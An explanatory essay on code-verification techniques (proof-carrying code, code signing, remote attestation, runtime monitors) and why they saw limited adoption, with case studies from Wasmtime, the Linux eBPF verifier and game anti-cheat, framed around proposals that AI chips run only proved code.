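# Why proof-carrying code and trusted computing saw limited adoption, and what that means for AI chips

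## Ways a machine can check code before running it

A computer normally runs whatever program its user loads. Code verification means that the computer, or another one in contact with it, first tests the program against some rule. A program that fails does not run or loses access to something. Since the 1990s, engineers have built these tests around mathematical proofs, digital signatures and hardware records of what a machine has loaded. App stores and games consoles depend on such tests.

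Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence would have chips check code before running it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that regulation require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. They compared the scheme to drug approval, with the chips enforcing the rules automatically. Ordinary computers acquired checks of this general kind long ago, so we can look at how those checks fared.

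One small program can illustrate most of the ideas. It opens a text file, counts the words and prints the total. A tampered copy does the same and then sends the file to a stranger's server. Someone watching the screen couldn't tell the two apart, because both print the right number.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one instruction in the word counter produces a completely different hash, so a computer that holds the original's hash can detect that the tampered copy is a different program. The comparison doesn't show whether the copy is malicious, because correcting a spelling mistake in the program would also change the hash. *Trusted Computing*, Schoen's 2003 analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, noted that a hash distinguishes programs "without conveying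 any sort of value judgment".

A digital signature ties a program's hash to a person or company. The signer keeps a private key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact program.

But the computer has to get the public key from somewhere, and something has to verify the software that does the checking. This chain ends at a component that nothing else verifies, called the root of trust. It is usually a key or a piece of code that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted". According to an international standard quoted in AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry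 in an Estonian glossary, the component must always behave as expected because nobody can detect it misbehaving.

The root belongs to a larger set, the trusted computing base, which is all the parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. An early specification by MITRE, a US research organisation, confined the term to an operating system's access controls. The later definition in ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a telecommunications glossary entry, also includes hardware and firmware. For the word counter's signature check, the base includes the chip, the start-up code, the operating system and the routine that compares signature with key. A flaw in any of them can undo the check. NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page gives this danger as the reason for building on a few highly reliable components. According to ATIS, security also depends on correct entry of the policy's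 settings. For example, a flawless checker will accept the wrong programs if its list of approved keys is wrong.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose the owner of the computer wants to enforce the rule that a program may not send anything over the network after it has read a file. The owner could do this in four quite different ways.

The most demanding way is to require a proof of how the program will behave. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced this method, called proof-carrying code, for operating systems. Whoever will run the program publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what programs may do. The programmer ships the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the code what statement needs proving, then checks that the enclosed proof establishes it. The check does not depend on who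 wrote the program. Tampering does not help an attacker, because altered code that still passes the check still obeys the policy. The tampered word counter could not carry a valid proof that it obeys the no-sending rule, because it breaks that rule.

A proof guarantees only what the policy covers. Necula and Lee tested their method on packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic an application needs. Their policy restricted which memory a filter could access and required every branch to go forward, which ensured that the filter would finish. A filter that selected the wrong packets could still have passed, because the policy set no conditions on the filter's output. The proof is also about a mathematical model of the processor, so its guarantee holds on a real chip only to the extent that the chip behaves like the model.

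A simpler method is to check that the code carries an approved party's signature. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes three roles: a developer who writes the code, a signer who guards the private key and approves requests, and a verifier, often part of the operating system, that tests signatures against keys stored on the device. A valid signature establishes who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show what the code does, so the computer will accept the tampered word counter if the signer carelessly approves it or a thief signs it with a stolen key.

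Cooper and colleagues list stolen keys and the signing of malicious code among the threats to code signing, but they treat it as optional for the signer to examine the code. Necula and Lee had pointed out 22 years earlier that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. They also expected signatures to be faster to check than proofs, and much faster to produce.

Another approach lets the computer run any code but records what it runs for others to read. During start-up, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and this hash is called a measurement. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core could then measure a program such as a word counter. On PCs, a standard security component called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can store the record. In remote attestation, hardware signs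 the record and the computer sends it to a remote party.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, separates the verifier, which appraises the record, from the relying party, which decides what to do about the result. One of its examples is a bank whose system refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. The bank's refusal doesn't stop the machine from running whatever its owner has loaded.

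Birkholz and colleagues qualify "good state" with the words "for some value of 'good'". This qualification matters because a record of hashes identifies software but does not describe how it behaves. A verifier with no reference value for this version of the word counter can determine only that the version is unfamiliar. A measurement taken when the program loads also does not cover later events, such as an attacker exploiting a bug while the program is running.

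A machine can also enforce limits while a program runs, as an alternative to checking it beforehand. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. One of its examples is a rule against sending after reading a file. The monitor for this rule starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. In the second state, any attempt to send ends the program. The monitor can enforce the rule without a proof, a key or any knowledge of the program's author. It lets the honest word counter finish, and it stops the tampered copy when that copy tries to send the file after printing its total.

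Before the run, however, the monitor's owner does not know what the program will attempt, and there are some rules that monitors cannot enforce. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes visible at some definite point within a single run. The file's owner probably wants to keep its contents from leaking, but monitors cannot enforce that rule, because whether information has flowed from one place to another depends partly on what the program would have done in other runs. The ban on sending is a stricter substitute, and it would also stop a harmless word counter that checked for updates after counting.

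Monitoring also takes time. In Necula and Lee's tests, packet filters that an interpreter checked at every step ran about ten times slower than proof-carrying ones. The proof-carrying filters were only about 25% faster than filters with checks inserted into the code itself.

### Whose rules the machine enforces

Four parties have an interest in these checks: the code producer, the device owner, the device manufacturer and an outside rule-maker. The manufacturer usually installs the root of trust. The outside rule-maker, such as a film studio, game publisher or government, wants a say in what the device runs but neither owns nor made it. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a console maker also publishes games.

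In Necula and Lee's design, the owner of the machine that runs the code sets the policy, and checking the code against it protects the owner from the code's producer. If someone else writes the policy, the same check restricts what the owner can run. Similarly, a list of approved signing keys defends against malware when the owner can edit it, but limits what the owner may install when only the manufacturer can.

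Schoen made this argument about attestation in particular. Attestation benefits owners when the recipient of the report shares their interests, for example when a service provider helps to detect unauthorised changes. It harms them when the recipient wants to dictate their choice of software. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, was harsher about the industry's specification for PCs. He wrote in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that machines built to it would be more trustworthy for software vendors and the content industry but less trustworthy for their owners. Twenty years later, Birkholz and colleagues listed a use that constrains owners without criticising it, in which a manufacturer wants to hide the details of a machine-learning model inside devices it has sold, and the possible attackers include the customer.

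Whether a check protects a device's owner or constrains them matters for engineering as much as for politics. Owners cooperate with a check that protects them by installing updates and reporting faults, and they have no reason to attack their own hardware. If the check constrains them, it has to withstand attacks by someone who has physical possession of the device for as long as they need and who may profit from breaking it. Owners may also be able to refuse the check. Schoen acknowledged that the TPM design let owners switch the chip off or withhold a report, but expected enormous pressure on them to comply once services began to require one.

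Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would constrain the chips' owners, because a company that bought the chips could not run its own unproved code on them. Evidence that a check works well against viruses is therefore weak evidence that it would work against an owner.

### What counts as adoption

People who say that a security technology "succeeded" or "failed" often mean different things. Four senses of adoption need separating:

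- Shipped: the devices that people buy contain the mechanism.
- Switched on: the mechanism is active on those devices.
- Used to enforce a rule: somebody makes a real consequence depend on the result.
- Effective against the person holding the device: an owner who wants to break the rule, and makes an effort to, usually fails.

Anti-cheating systems in PC games can use hardware that is already widespread, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). According to a 2025 article promoting the TPM in the trade magazine Intelligent CISO, more than two billion devices contain one. Windows 11 requires the second generation, TPM 2.0 (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims*, 2026).

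A machine may have a checking feature that is not switched on. EA's *Secure Boot Information* (2025) announced that the shooting game *Battlefield 6* would require Secure Boot, a start-up process in which each stage runs only if the machine accepts its signature. EA_Leeuw, a company community manager, reported in a *Battlefield 6* update that the share of players with Secure Boot active rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the game's open trial. After launch, only 1.5% of PC players could not activate it. Evidently many of these machines already had the feature, but their owners had lacked a reason to use it. The figures cover only people keen enough to try a new shooting game, so they are a poor guide to PCs in general.

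Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, has gone further by penalizing players whose PCs fail remote attestation. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) said that Microsoft's servers would verify players' TPM and Secure Boot settings from the November launch of *Black Ops 7*. Under its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026), players whose PCs fail go into a separate pool, where they can play only one playlist in each of two games. Some of these players have done nothing wrong, because faulty hardware or firmware can also cause a failure. Activision admits this and says the repair has to come from the manufacturer.

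It is less clear whether such rules stop determined cheaters. EA estimates that at least one suspected cheater spoiled about 2% of matches in the week after *Battlefield 6* launched. EA's *Battlefield 6* metrics update (2026) put the share at 6.59% at the end of June 2026, with the Secure Boot requirement in place. EA blames part of the rise on its decision to warn players before it enforces a TPM requirement as well. EA_Leeuw had already written of Secure Boot that "It can be circumvented, everything can", while arguing that attempts to get round it help the company to spot cheaters. The estimate doesn't separate people who defeated Secure Boot from those who cheated by some other route, so it shows that cheating continued under the requirement but not how often the check itself failed.

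Some of these technologies saw limited adoption only in certain senses. Proof-carrying code saw limited adoption in all four, because few systems ever shipped with a proof checker. The TPM shipped in enormous numbers, but PCs made only limited use of it to enforce an outsider's rules. Phones and consoles routinely check signatures, though how well those checks hold against the owner is an open question. A rule that AI chips refuse unproved code would have to succeed in all four senses, since the chips' owner is the party with a motive to get round it.

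## How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee presented proof-carrying code in 1996 as a solution to a problem in operating systems. An application can often work faster if part of it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a mistake there can corrupt the whole machine. There must therefore be some assurance that outside code is safe before the kernel runs it. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies the code also supplies a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof can take a lot of time and ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from a permitted rule.

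### From safety policy to running code

The recipient begins by publishing a safety policy, which has three parts. The precondition states what the recipient guarantees about the machine when the program starts, such as which memory addresses the program may use. The verification-condition generator is a procedure that goes through a program's instructions and produces a logical formula, the safety predicate. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The axioms are the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. The process then runs as follows:

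1. The producer runs the generator on the program and obtains its safety predicate.
2. The producer proves the predicate from the axioms and ships the proof with the native code, the instructions that the processor executes directly.
3. The recipient runs the generator on the code that arrived, and so obtains the predicate without relying on the producer.
4. The recipient checks that the enclosed proof establishes this predicate. If it does, the recipient can run the code as often as it likes with no further checks.

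Necula and Lee defined safety using an abstract machine, an idealised processor that tests every memory access before making it. If a program tries to read an unreadable address or write to an unwritable one, the machine has no next step and gets stuck. A program is safe if the machine never gets stuck running it. The real processor, a DEC Alpha, makes no such tests. But once a proof shows that every test would succeed, the program behaves the same without them and can run at full speed.

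### A worked example

Suppose a kernel keeps a table with an entry for each running process. Each entry has two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code in the kernel to work on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is non-zero, and it may not access the rest of the table.

When the kernel calls the code, it puts the address of the tag in a register called r0. The data word is then at address r0 + 8. In slightly simplified notation, the precondition is:

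> readable(r0), and readable(r0 + 8), and if the tag ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8)

The precondition also states that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number. It permits access to no other address, so a producer cannot prove that access to another process's entry is safe.

The program below adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. It is a simplified version of Necula and Lee's, with five instructions and a return. The right-hand column shows what must be true just before each instruction for the rest of the program to be safe. The generator fills in this column from the bottom up.

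| Line | Instruction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the tag from address r0 into r2 | readable(r0), and readable(r0 + 8), and if the tag ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | Load the data word from address r0 + 8 into r1 | readable(r0 + 8), and if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
| 3 | Add 1 to r1 | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
| 4 | If r2 = 0, go to line 6 | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
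| 5 | Store r1 at address r0 + 8 | writable(r0 + 8) |
| 6 | Return | nothing |

The return adds no requirement, because this policy sets no conditions on the machine's state when the program ends. The store on line 5 requires a writable address. Line 4 jumps to the return if r2 is zero and otherwise continues to the store, so the address must be writable only when r2 is non-zero. The addition on line 3 doesn't change this condition, because r1, which the generator would replace with r1 + 1, doesn't appear in it. Each load adds a requirement that its address be readable. The load on line 1 also puts the tag into r2, so the generator replaces "r2" in the condition with "the tag".

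The safety predicate is the statement that, for all possible contents of the registers and memory, the precondition implies the condition on line 1. The proof starts by assuming the precondition. The condition on line 1 has three parts, each of which is a clause of the precondition, so the condition follows.

Necula and Lee's own program has one more instruction and is deliberately awkward, to show that the tricks programmers use to speed up code don't interfere with proofs. It overwrites r0 early on and finds the tag by subtracting 8 from the address of the data word. The proof then needs an extra step showing that adding 8 to r0 and then subtracting 8 gives back r0. In the processor's wrap-around arithmetic, this holds only if r0 started as a valid 64-bit number, which is why the precondition has that clause. Their software found the proof automatically, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds.

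Without the branch on line 4, the program would store the new value whatever the tag is. The condition on line 1 would become readable(r0), and readable(r0 + 8), and writable(r0 + 8), with no "if". In a machine state where the tag is 0 and the data word is read-only, the precondition is true, because its last clause applies only to non-zero tags, but writable(r0 + 8) is false. The safety predicate covers every machine state, so this one state makes it false. Sound axioms can't prove a false statement, so the producer will never find a proof.

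The checker would also reject a program from an honest producer who left out the branch because the producer's own tag is never zero. The program would be harmless, but the precondition doesn't say that the tag is never zero, so the proof can't use that fact.

### Why tampering is caught or harmless

If an attacker intercepts the program on its way to the kernel and deletes the branch, the kernel computes the predicate for the altered code. This predicate now requires writable(r0 + 8) unconditionally. The enclosed proof proves only a weaker statement, so the kernel rejects the program. If the attacker edits the proof instead, either one of its steps no longer follows or it proves the wrong statement.

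The attacker could also change line 3 to add 1,000 instead of 1. The safety predicate doesn't depend on the number added, so the old proof is still valid and the kernel runs the altered code. Necula and Lee count such changes as harmless because the code still obeys the policy, but an error of 999 in the data word may harm the process that owns it. If the recipient needs the value to be correct, it has to add a condition on the value to the policy.

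Replacing both the code and the proof gains the attacker no more than this, so the scheme needs no signatures or keys.

All of this depends on the checker being correct. Necula and Lee wrote proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a notation in which each logical statement corresponds to a type and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof then amounts to type checking, which compilers routinely do to confirm, for example, that a program doesn't use text as a number. Their checker was about five pages of C.

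### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters that they wrote by hand in DEC Alpha assembly language, the human-readable form of the processor's instructions. The policy limited the filters' memory access, banned backward jumps and guaranteed that every packet they received would be at least 64 bytes long. Each binary contained the code, the proof and a symbol table for decoding the proof. The proofs were about three times as large as the code.

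| Filter accepts | Instructions | Binary (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They then timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, and compared them with three other ways of running untrusted filters safely. The Berkeley Packet Filter interprets a restricted language and checks each memory access as it happens. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the native code. The third was to write the filters in the safe subset of Modula-3, a language whose compiler adds the necessary checks.

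The proof-carrying filters were the fastest in every case. They ran about twice as fast as the Modula-3 filters, ten times as fast as the Berkeley interpreter, and 25% faster than the filters that used software fault isolation. The last comparison is the most informative, because Necula and Lee made the fault-isolated filters by adding checks to the same hand-written code. The other two also reflect the difference between hand-tuned assembly language and an interpreter or an ordinary compiler.

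A filter has to run for a while before its speed makes up for the time spent checking its proof. The TCP filter broke even with the Berkeley filter after 1,200 packets, with Modula-3 after 10,500 and with software fault isolation after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest wait was less than half a minute.

The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee called "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no help. Otherwise, a programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic. The prover kept these facts and could eventually handle most practical packet filters automatically.

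### Loops and types

The backward calculation works because the filters never jump backwards. In a program with a loop, the generator would run forever. The standard remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The proof must show that the invariant holds when the program first reaches the loop, and that if it holds at the start of one pass, it still holds at the start of the next. By induction, it then holds for any number of passes.

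Necula and Lee tried this on a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network packets. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version in C, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the invariant by hand, and they thought finding invariants was the main obstacle to automatic proofs for assembly language in general.

Necula proved in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that a program with a provable safety predicate reads only memory that the policy permits and, if it finishes, meets the policy's conditions on the result. He also applied the method to a richer policy. Programs in Standard ML, which has strict rules about data types, sometimes call routines in other languages that could break those rules. He wrote such a routine in assembly language to add up the numbers in a list, and proved that it treated lists as lists and integers as integers. The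 loop invariant was simply that one register held a list and another held an integer. Invariants for policies about types generally have this form, so a compiler that tracks types can write them down.

### Compilers that produce the proofs

*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler that translated a type-safe subset of C into Alpha assembly language and added the loop invariants as annotations. A theorem prover then produced a proof that the output was safe.

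The prover could work without human help because it only had to repeat reasoning that the compiler had already done. For example, safe languages check that a program doesn't read past the end of an array. These checks slow the program down, so Touchstone removed any check it could show would always succeed. The prover then had to prove the same fact, and provers are usually better at arithmetic than compilers.

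On eight test programs, the compiled code ran about 10% faster on average than code from the free GNU compiler and about 12% slower than code from DEC's own compiler. The proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the code, and the annotations added another 30%. Compiling took 72% of the total time and proving took 22%. Generating the predicates and checking the proofs, the only steps a recipient would have to repeat, took about 3% each.

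Three of the eight programs needed a one-line hint from the programmer before Touchstone could remove their array checks. In two others, some checks had to stay because proving them unnecessary required complicated facts about the whole program. A program that keeps its checks is still provably safe, but it runs more slowly.

Touchstone's proofs also helped its developers find compiler bugs, even when no untrusted code was involved. If a bug produced unsafe output, the proof failed and the developers found out at once. During development, they met only one compiler bug that the proofs didn't catch.

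The next step was to apply proof-carrying code to a widely used language. In *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000), a team at Cedilla Systems described Special J, a compiler that turned Java programs into native code for Intel processors, with a proof that the code respected Java's type rules. Java programs normally travel as bytecode, an intermediate form that the recipient's computer checks and then interprets or compiles. With Special J, the recipient could run fast native code and keep the safety guarantee. The prototype handled objects and exceptions but not yet threads, which let a program do several things at once, and it could not load new parts of a program while it was running.

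### Smaller proofs

Necula and Lee warned from the start that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program length, particularly when a program has many conditional branches in a row. They had not seen this happen in their own small examples.

Much of the proofs' bulk came from repetition. *Proof-Carrying Code*, a later textbook chapter by Necula with the same title as the 1997 paper, gives a small example. The statement "if F, then F and F" contains F three times, but its proof in the Edinburgh notation contains F six times. If F is a long formula, the waste is considerable. A more compact notation leaves out the copies, and the checker fills them in while checking the proof.

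For Special J, Colby and colleagues reported proofs of 10–40% of the size of the code, and expected a new technique to reduce this to 5–10%. Necula's *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (2001) described such a technique. The recipient runs a simple theorem prover, which often reaches a point where several rules might apply. An ordinary prover would try them in turn, but here the producer sends a string of bits, called an oracle, that specifies which rule to use. If the prover completes the proof, the recipient accepts the code. A wrong or malicious string can only lead the prover to a dead end. The oracles were about 15% of the size of the machine code and less than a tenth of the size of the proofs they replaced, and the system handled Java programs of up to 100,000 lines.

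### Typed assembly language

Morrisett, Walker and Crary took a different approach with typed assembly language in 1998. Most compilers check types in the source program and then discard them. A compiler for typed assembly language keeps them through every stage of translation, so its output includes the type of data each register should hold at each point. The recipient runs a type checker on this output and needs no separate proof.

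Relying on a type system removes the need for a theorem prover, but it narrows the range of policies, because the recipient can check only what the types can express. It also restricts how the compiler can arrange the code. Necula notes that the checker has to treat some groups of instructions, such as those that access an array, as single units. Necula and Lee pointed out that the checker could not verify memory safety once a compiler had removed array checks, whereas Touchstone's proofs could still establish it.

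### Shrinking the trusted base

A recipient of proof-carrying code has to trust the verification-condition generator, the axioms and the proof checker, but not the producer, the compiler or the theorem prover. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) argued that this was still too much to trust. The generator in Cedilla's system ran to 23,000 lines of C. A bug could make it produce the wrong formula, and the recipient would then check a valid proof of that wrong formula. The axioms also included rules about a particular language's types, and only people, not machines, had checked that those rules were sound.

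Appel's alternative removes the generator. It describes the processor in the logic itself, with each instruction as a relation between the registers and memory before it runs and after. The safety policy adds conditions to these descriptions. For example, a load has a next state only if its address is readable. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. This is the same idea as the abstract machine of 1996, but a person can read the definition directly instead of trusting a large program that implements it.

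This approach requires the producer to prove, from basic logic and arithmetic, every rule about types that earlier systems took as an axiom, such as the rule that a pointer to a pair leads to the pair's first member. In return, the producer can use a new type system without asking the recipient to change anything. By 2001, Appel's group at Princeton had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, but it still had only a tentative way of handling data structures that a program can modify after creating them, which most ordinary programs use.

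In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) measured how small the trusted part could get. Their system for Sparc processors had a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. They put Special J's at 36,000 lines and those of ordinary Java systems at 50,000 to 200,000. They also cited a rate of about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early web browsers with Java. At that rate, 2,700 lines would contain about one such bug, though the rate is only a rough guide for such different software.

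Most of those lines, 1,865 of them, state what "safe" means, and more than half of these describe what the Sparc's instructions do. Appel and colleagues stress that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem, so every definition behind the word "safe" needs as much trust as the checker does. To keep the checker simple, they rejected the oracle technique and accepted somewhat larger proofs.

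### Policies beyond memory safety

Nearly all of these systems proved that programs respect memory and types. The method itself is more general, and Necula's textbook chapter shows how it could enforce Schneider's rule against sending data after reading a file. The generator keeps a symbolic history of the program's reads and sends, and requires a proof at every send that the history is still "public". Necula supplies three axioms:

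- An empty history is public.
- A public history stays public after a send.
- Any history that ends with a read is private.

The unmodified word counter never sends anything, so its producer has nothing to prove. The producer of the tampered copy would have to prove that a history ending with a read is public, and this can't be derived from the axioms.

According to Necula, proof-carrying code can in principle enforce any safety policy that an interpreter could enforce by watching the program run. It can also enforce properties that are hard to check while the program runs, such as that a routine will finish within a fixed number of instructions. But each new set of axioms needs its own proof of soundness, because a mistaken axiom could let unsafe programs through.

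The producer also can't rely on the compiler to generate this proof automatically, as Touchstone and Special J did for type safety. Those compilers could supply proofs because their source languages already guaranteed type safety, but neither language guarantees anything about sending after reading. A producer could work around this by having the program record in a register whether it has read a file, and test that register before every send. The proof then only has to show that the test comes before every send, but the program again spends time on checks while it runs.

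## Why few systems use proof-carrying code

In 1996, Necula and Lee named the difficulty of automating proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of their method. They could work around it by inserting a run-time check wherever a proof was too hard, though this slowed the program somewhat. By 2000, Touchstone and Special J could produce proofs of type safety with almost no human help. Few systems adopted proof-carrying code even then, so the difficulty of producing proofs can't be the whole explanation.

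### Substitutes that were good enough

A recipient who only wants programs to stay within their own memory has easier options, such as software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the program instead of requiring a proof. According to Necula and Lee, these checks add little overhead if they cover only writes to memory. The overhead can reach 20% if they also cover reads and the program often communicates with other components, but that is still modest given that no proof is needed.

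Java was a more important rival. The recipient's computer checks a Java program's types when the program arrives and its array bounds while it runs. Necula and Lee objected that Java's bytecode could describe only a few basic data types, so it could not express a rule like the one about tags and data words in their kernel table. But most people who downloaded Java programs did not need such rules. They wanted memory safety, which Java provided without extra work by the programmer.

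For type safety, then, proof-carrying code could mainly add speed. Producers and recipients also had to adopt it together, since neither benefits unless producers ship proofs and recipients check them.

Java later adopted part of the idea. Its original verifier worked out the type of every value by going over the code repeatedly until the types stopped changing. Newer Java compilers record the types at certain points in the program, so the verifier only has to check them in a single pass. The verifier rejects any program with a false annotation, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the compiler. This step was easy because Java's type rules were already the policy and every Java compiler already worked out the types.

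### Wasmtime's experiment

Wasmtime is a program that runs WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for browsers and servers. Its main compiler, Cranelift, translates WebAssembly into native code. A server can run many customers' programs in one process, where only the way Cranelift calculates and checks memory addresses keeps them separate. This is a form of software fault isolation, and it makes the compiler part of the trusted computing base.

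*Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm* (Fallin, 2025) describes bugs in Cranelift, a WebAssembly compiler. WebAssembly addresses are usually 32-bit numbers, while the processor uses 64 bits. In 2021, Cranelift's developers found that it sometimes saved an address as 32 bits and reloaded it as a signed number. An address of 3 GiB came back as minus 1 GiB, so the program could reach memory that belonged to someone else. A similar bug followed in 2023. Fallin, one of the developers, said such bugs appeared about once every two years despite heavy testing.

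Cranelift's team was too small to prove the whole compiler correct, which Fallin thought might take 100 engineer-years, but it could check each compiled program instead. An existing tool, VeriWasm, did this by analysing the machine code from scratch, but a prototype based on it added 30% to compile time. Fallin explained that VeriWasm also relied on memory accesses having one predictable form, and the newer Cranelift produced many others.

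Proof-carrying code was expected to make checking faster. Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, attaches facts to values, such as "this number is below 4 GiB" or "this address lies within the program's memory". After Cranelift has chosen the machine instructions, a checker confirms that the facts still hold and that they justify each memory access. The compiler and the checker run on the same machine, so this was a narrower use than Necula and Lee's, in which the proof is sent with the program.

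The check worked for static memories, for which Wasmtime reserves so much address space that any 32-bit address is harmless. It added only 1% to compile time. Dynamic memories were much harder, because the code has to compare each address with the memory's current size. The comparison takes several instructions, and the optimiser can merge parts of the checks for different memories, so one value may need a separate limit for every memory. The work can then grow with the square of the program's size. Fallin tried about four ways to represent these limits, including a solver for systems of inequalities, but none was satisfactory. Another idea was to keep each bounds check as one unit that the optimiser couldn't split.

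Fallin's accounts of how far the feature got are inconsistent. cfallin's *PCC* (2023), a change Fallin submitted in November 2023, was supposed to complete the work for both static and dynamic memories. cfallin's *PCC* (2026), which proposes removing the feature, acknowledges that it never worked for dynamic memories. The 2023 change included a test on several memory configurations, but not fuzzing, which runs software on large numbers of random inputs. Fallin later proposed fuzzing the feature, but only for static memories.

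Fallin had built the feature in spare time and went on three months' parental leave just before adding it to the tests that run on every change to Wasmtime. Priorities had shifted by the time Fallin came back. The compiler kept improving and the checker fell behind. In February 2026, *PCC regression notification* (joell, 2026) reported that a program that loaded in version 37 failed the proof check in version 38. The error was "UnimplementedInst", which suggests that the checker had no rule for an instruction the compiler now used. Another user pointed out that the documentation still described the feature as suitable for production. Fallin agreed that this was "aspirational" and removed the feature on 31 March.

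Nobody had to write these proofs by hand, and the policy was fairly simple. The technical problem with dynamic memories mattered, but so did the lack of time to update the checker whenever the compiler changed.

A proof about the compiler can go out of date too. Nine days after the removal, Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. One was a critical bug that let programs escape Cranelift's sandbox on Arm processors. Researchers had formally verified the rules by which Cranelift chooses instructions, but nobody had updated their model to include the version 32 changes that introduced the bug. The updated model detects it immediately. The stale model was more dangerous than the stale proof checker, because users complain when a checker rejects good programs, but a model of the compiler can miss a security hole without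 anyone noticing.

### Why Linux looks for proofs inside the kernel

Linux needs to run outside code safely in its kernel, the problem that Necula and Lee started with. eBPF, a successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter, lets developers load small programs into the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. Before a program runs, the kernel's verifier follows its possible paths and tracks the range of values that each register might hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is safe and that the program will finish.

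The verifier therefore has to find a proof as well as check it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) says the advantage is that the kernel doesn't have to trust the compiler or any other outside software. Proof-carrying code has the same advantage, but Linux's approach is more convenient for developers, who can submit ordinary compiled programs without proofs.

This convenience makes the kernel more complex, because it has to reconstruct facts that the compiler may already have established. The verifier had about 10,000 lines of code in 2021, according to Nelson, Wang and Torlak's *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, while Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages long. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) found 22 security-related bugs in the verifier from 2021 and 2022.

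Nelson and colleagues give an example from 2018. When a program cut a number down to 32 bits and then shifted it right, the verifier calculated the two steps in the opposite order. An attacker could use this to make the verifier record a 2 when the number was really 0. After the program subtracted 2, the real value was −2 and the recorded value was 0. The verifier then approved a write to the first byte of an array, but the program wrote to a location two bytes before the start of the array.

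The verifier also rejects some safe programs because it tracks only approximate ranges of values. In one example (Sun, *bpf*), a calculation can produce only 0 or −134, so the program's branch for −136 can never run. The verifier doesn't keep the exact values, so it analyses that branch anyway, finds an error there and rejects the program.

Developers often have to rewrite correct code until the eBPF verifier accepts it, or split a large program into pieces. The error messages are not much help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied 235 rejections and found that a message reports where the verifier stopped rather than where the program lost the information that the proof needed.

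Kernel developers have added helper functions to make up for what the verifier won't allow. These are ordinary kernel routines that eBPF programs can call. Linux 5.18 had 249 of them, and the verifier doesn't analyse their code. Jia and colleagues crashed the kernel with an approved program that gave a helper a data structure containing an invalid pointer. The verifier is also supposed to guarantee that programs finish, but they wrote an approved program that ran for 800 seconds and calculated that a longer version could run for millions of years. Shipping a proof with the program wouldn't solve this unless the safety policy also described what every helper does.

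### Attempts to bring proofs back

To avoid adding more to the verifier, Nelson and colleagues proposed freezing the kernel's part of verification and having applications supply proofs, in an abstract for the 2021 Linux Plumbers Conference. For their prototype, Exoverifier, they wrote a new verifier in Lean, a language and program for writing and checking formal proofs. They proved once that this verifier accepts only safe programs. Each program's proof then had to show only that the verifier accepts that program.

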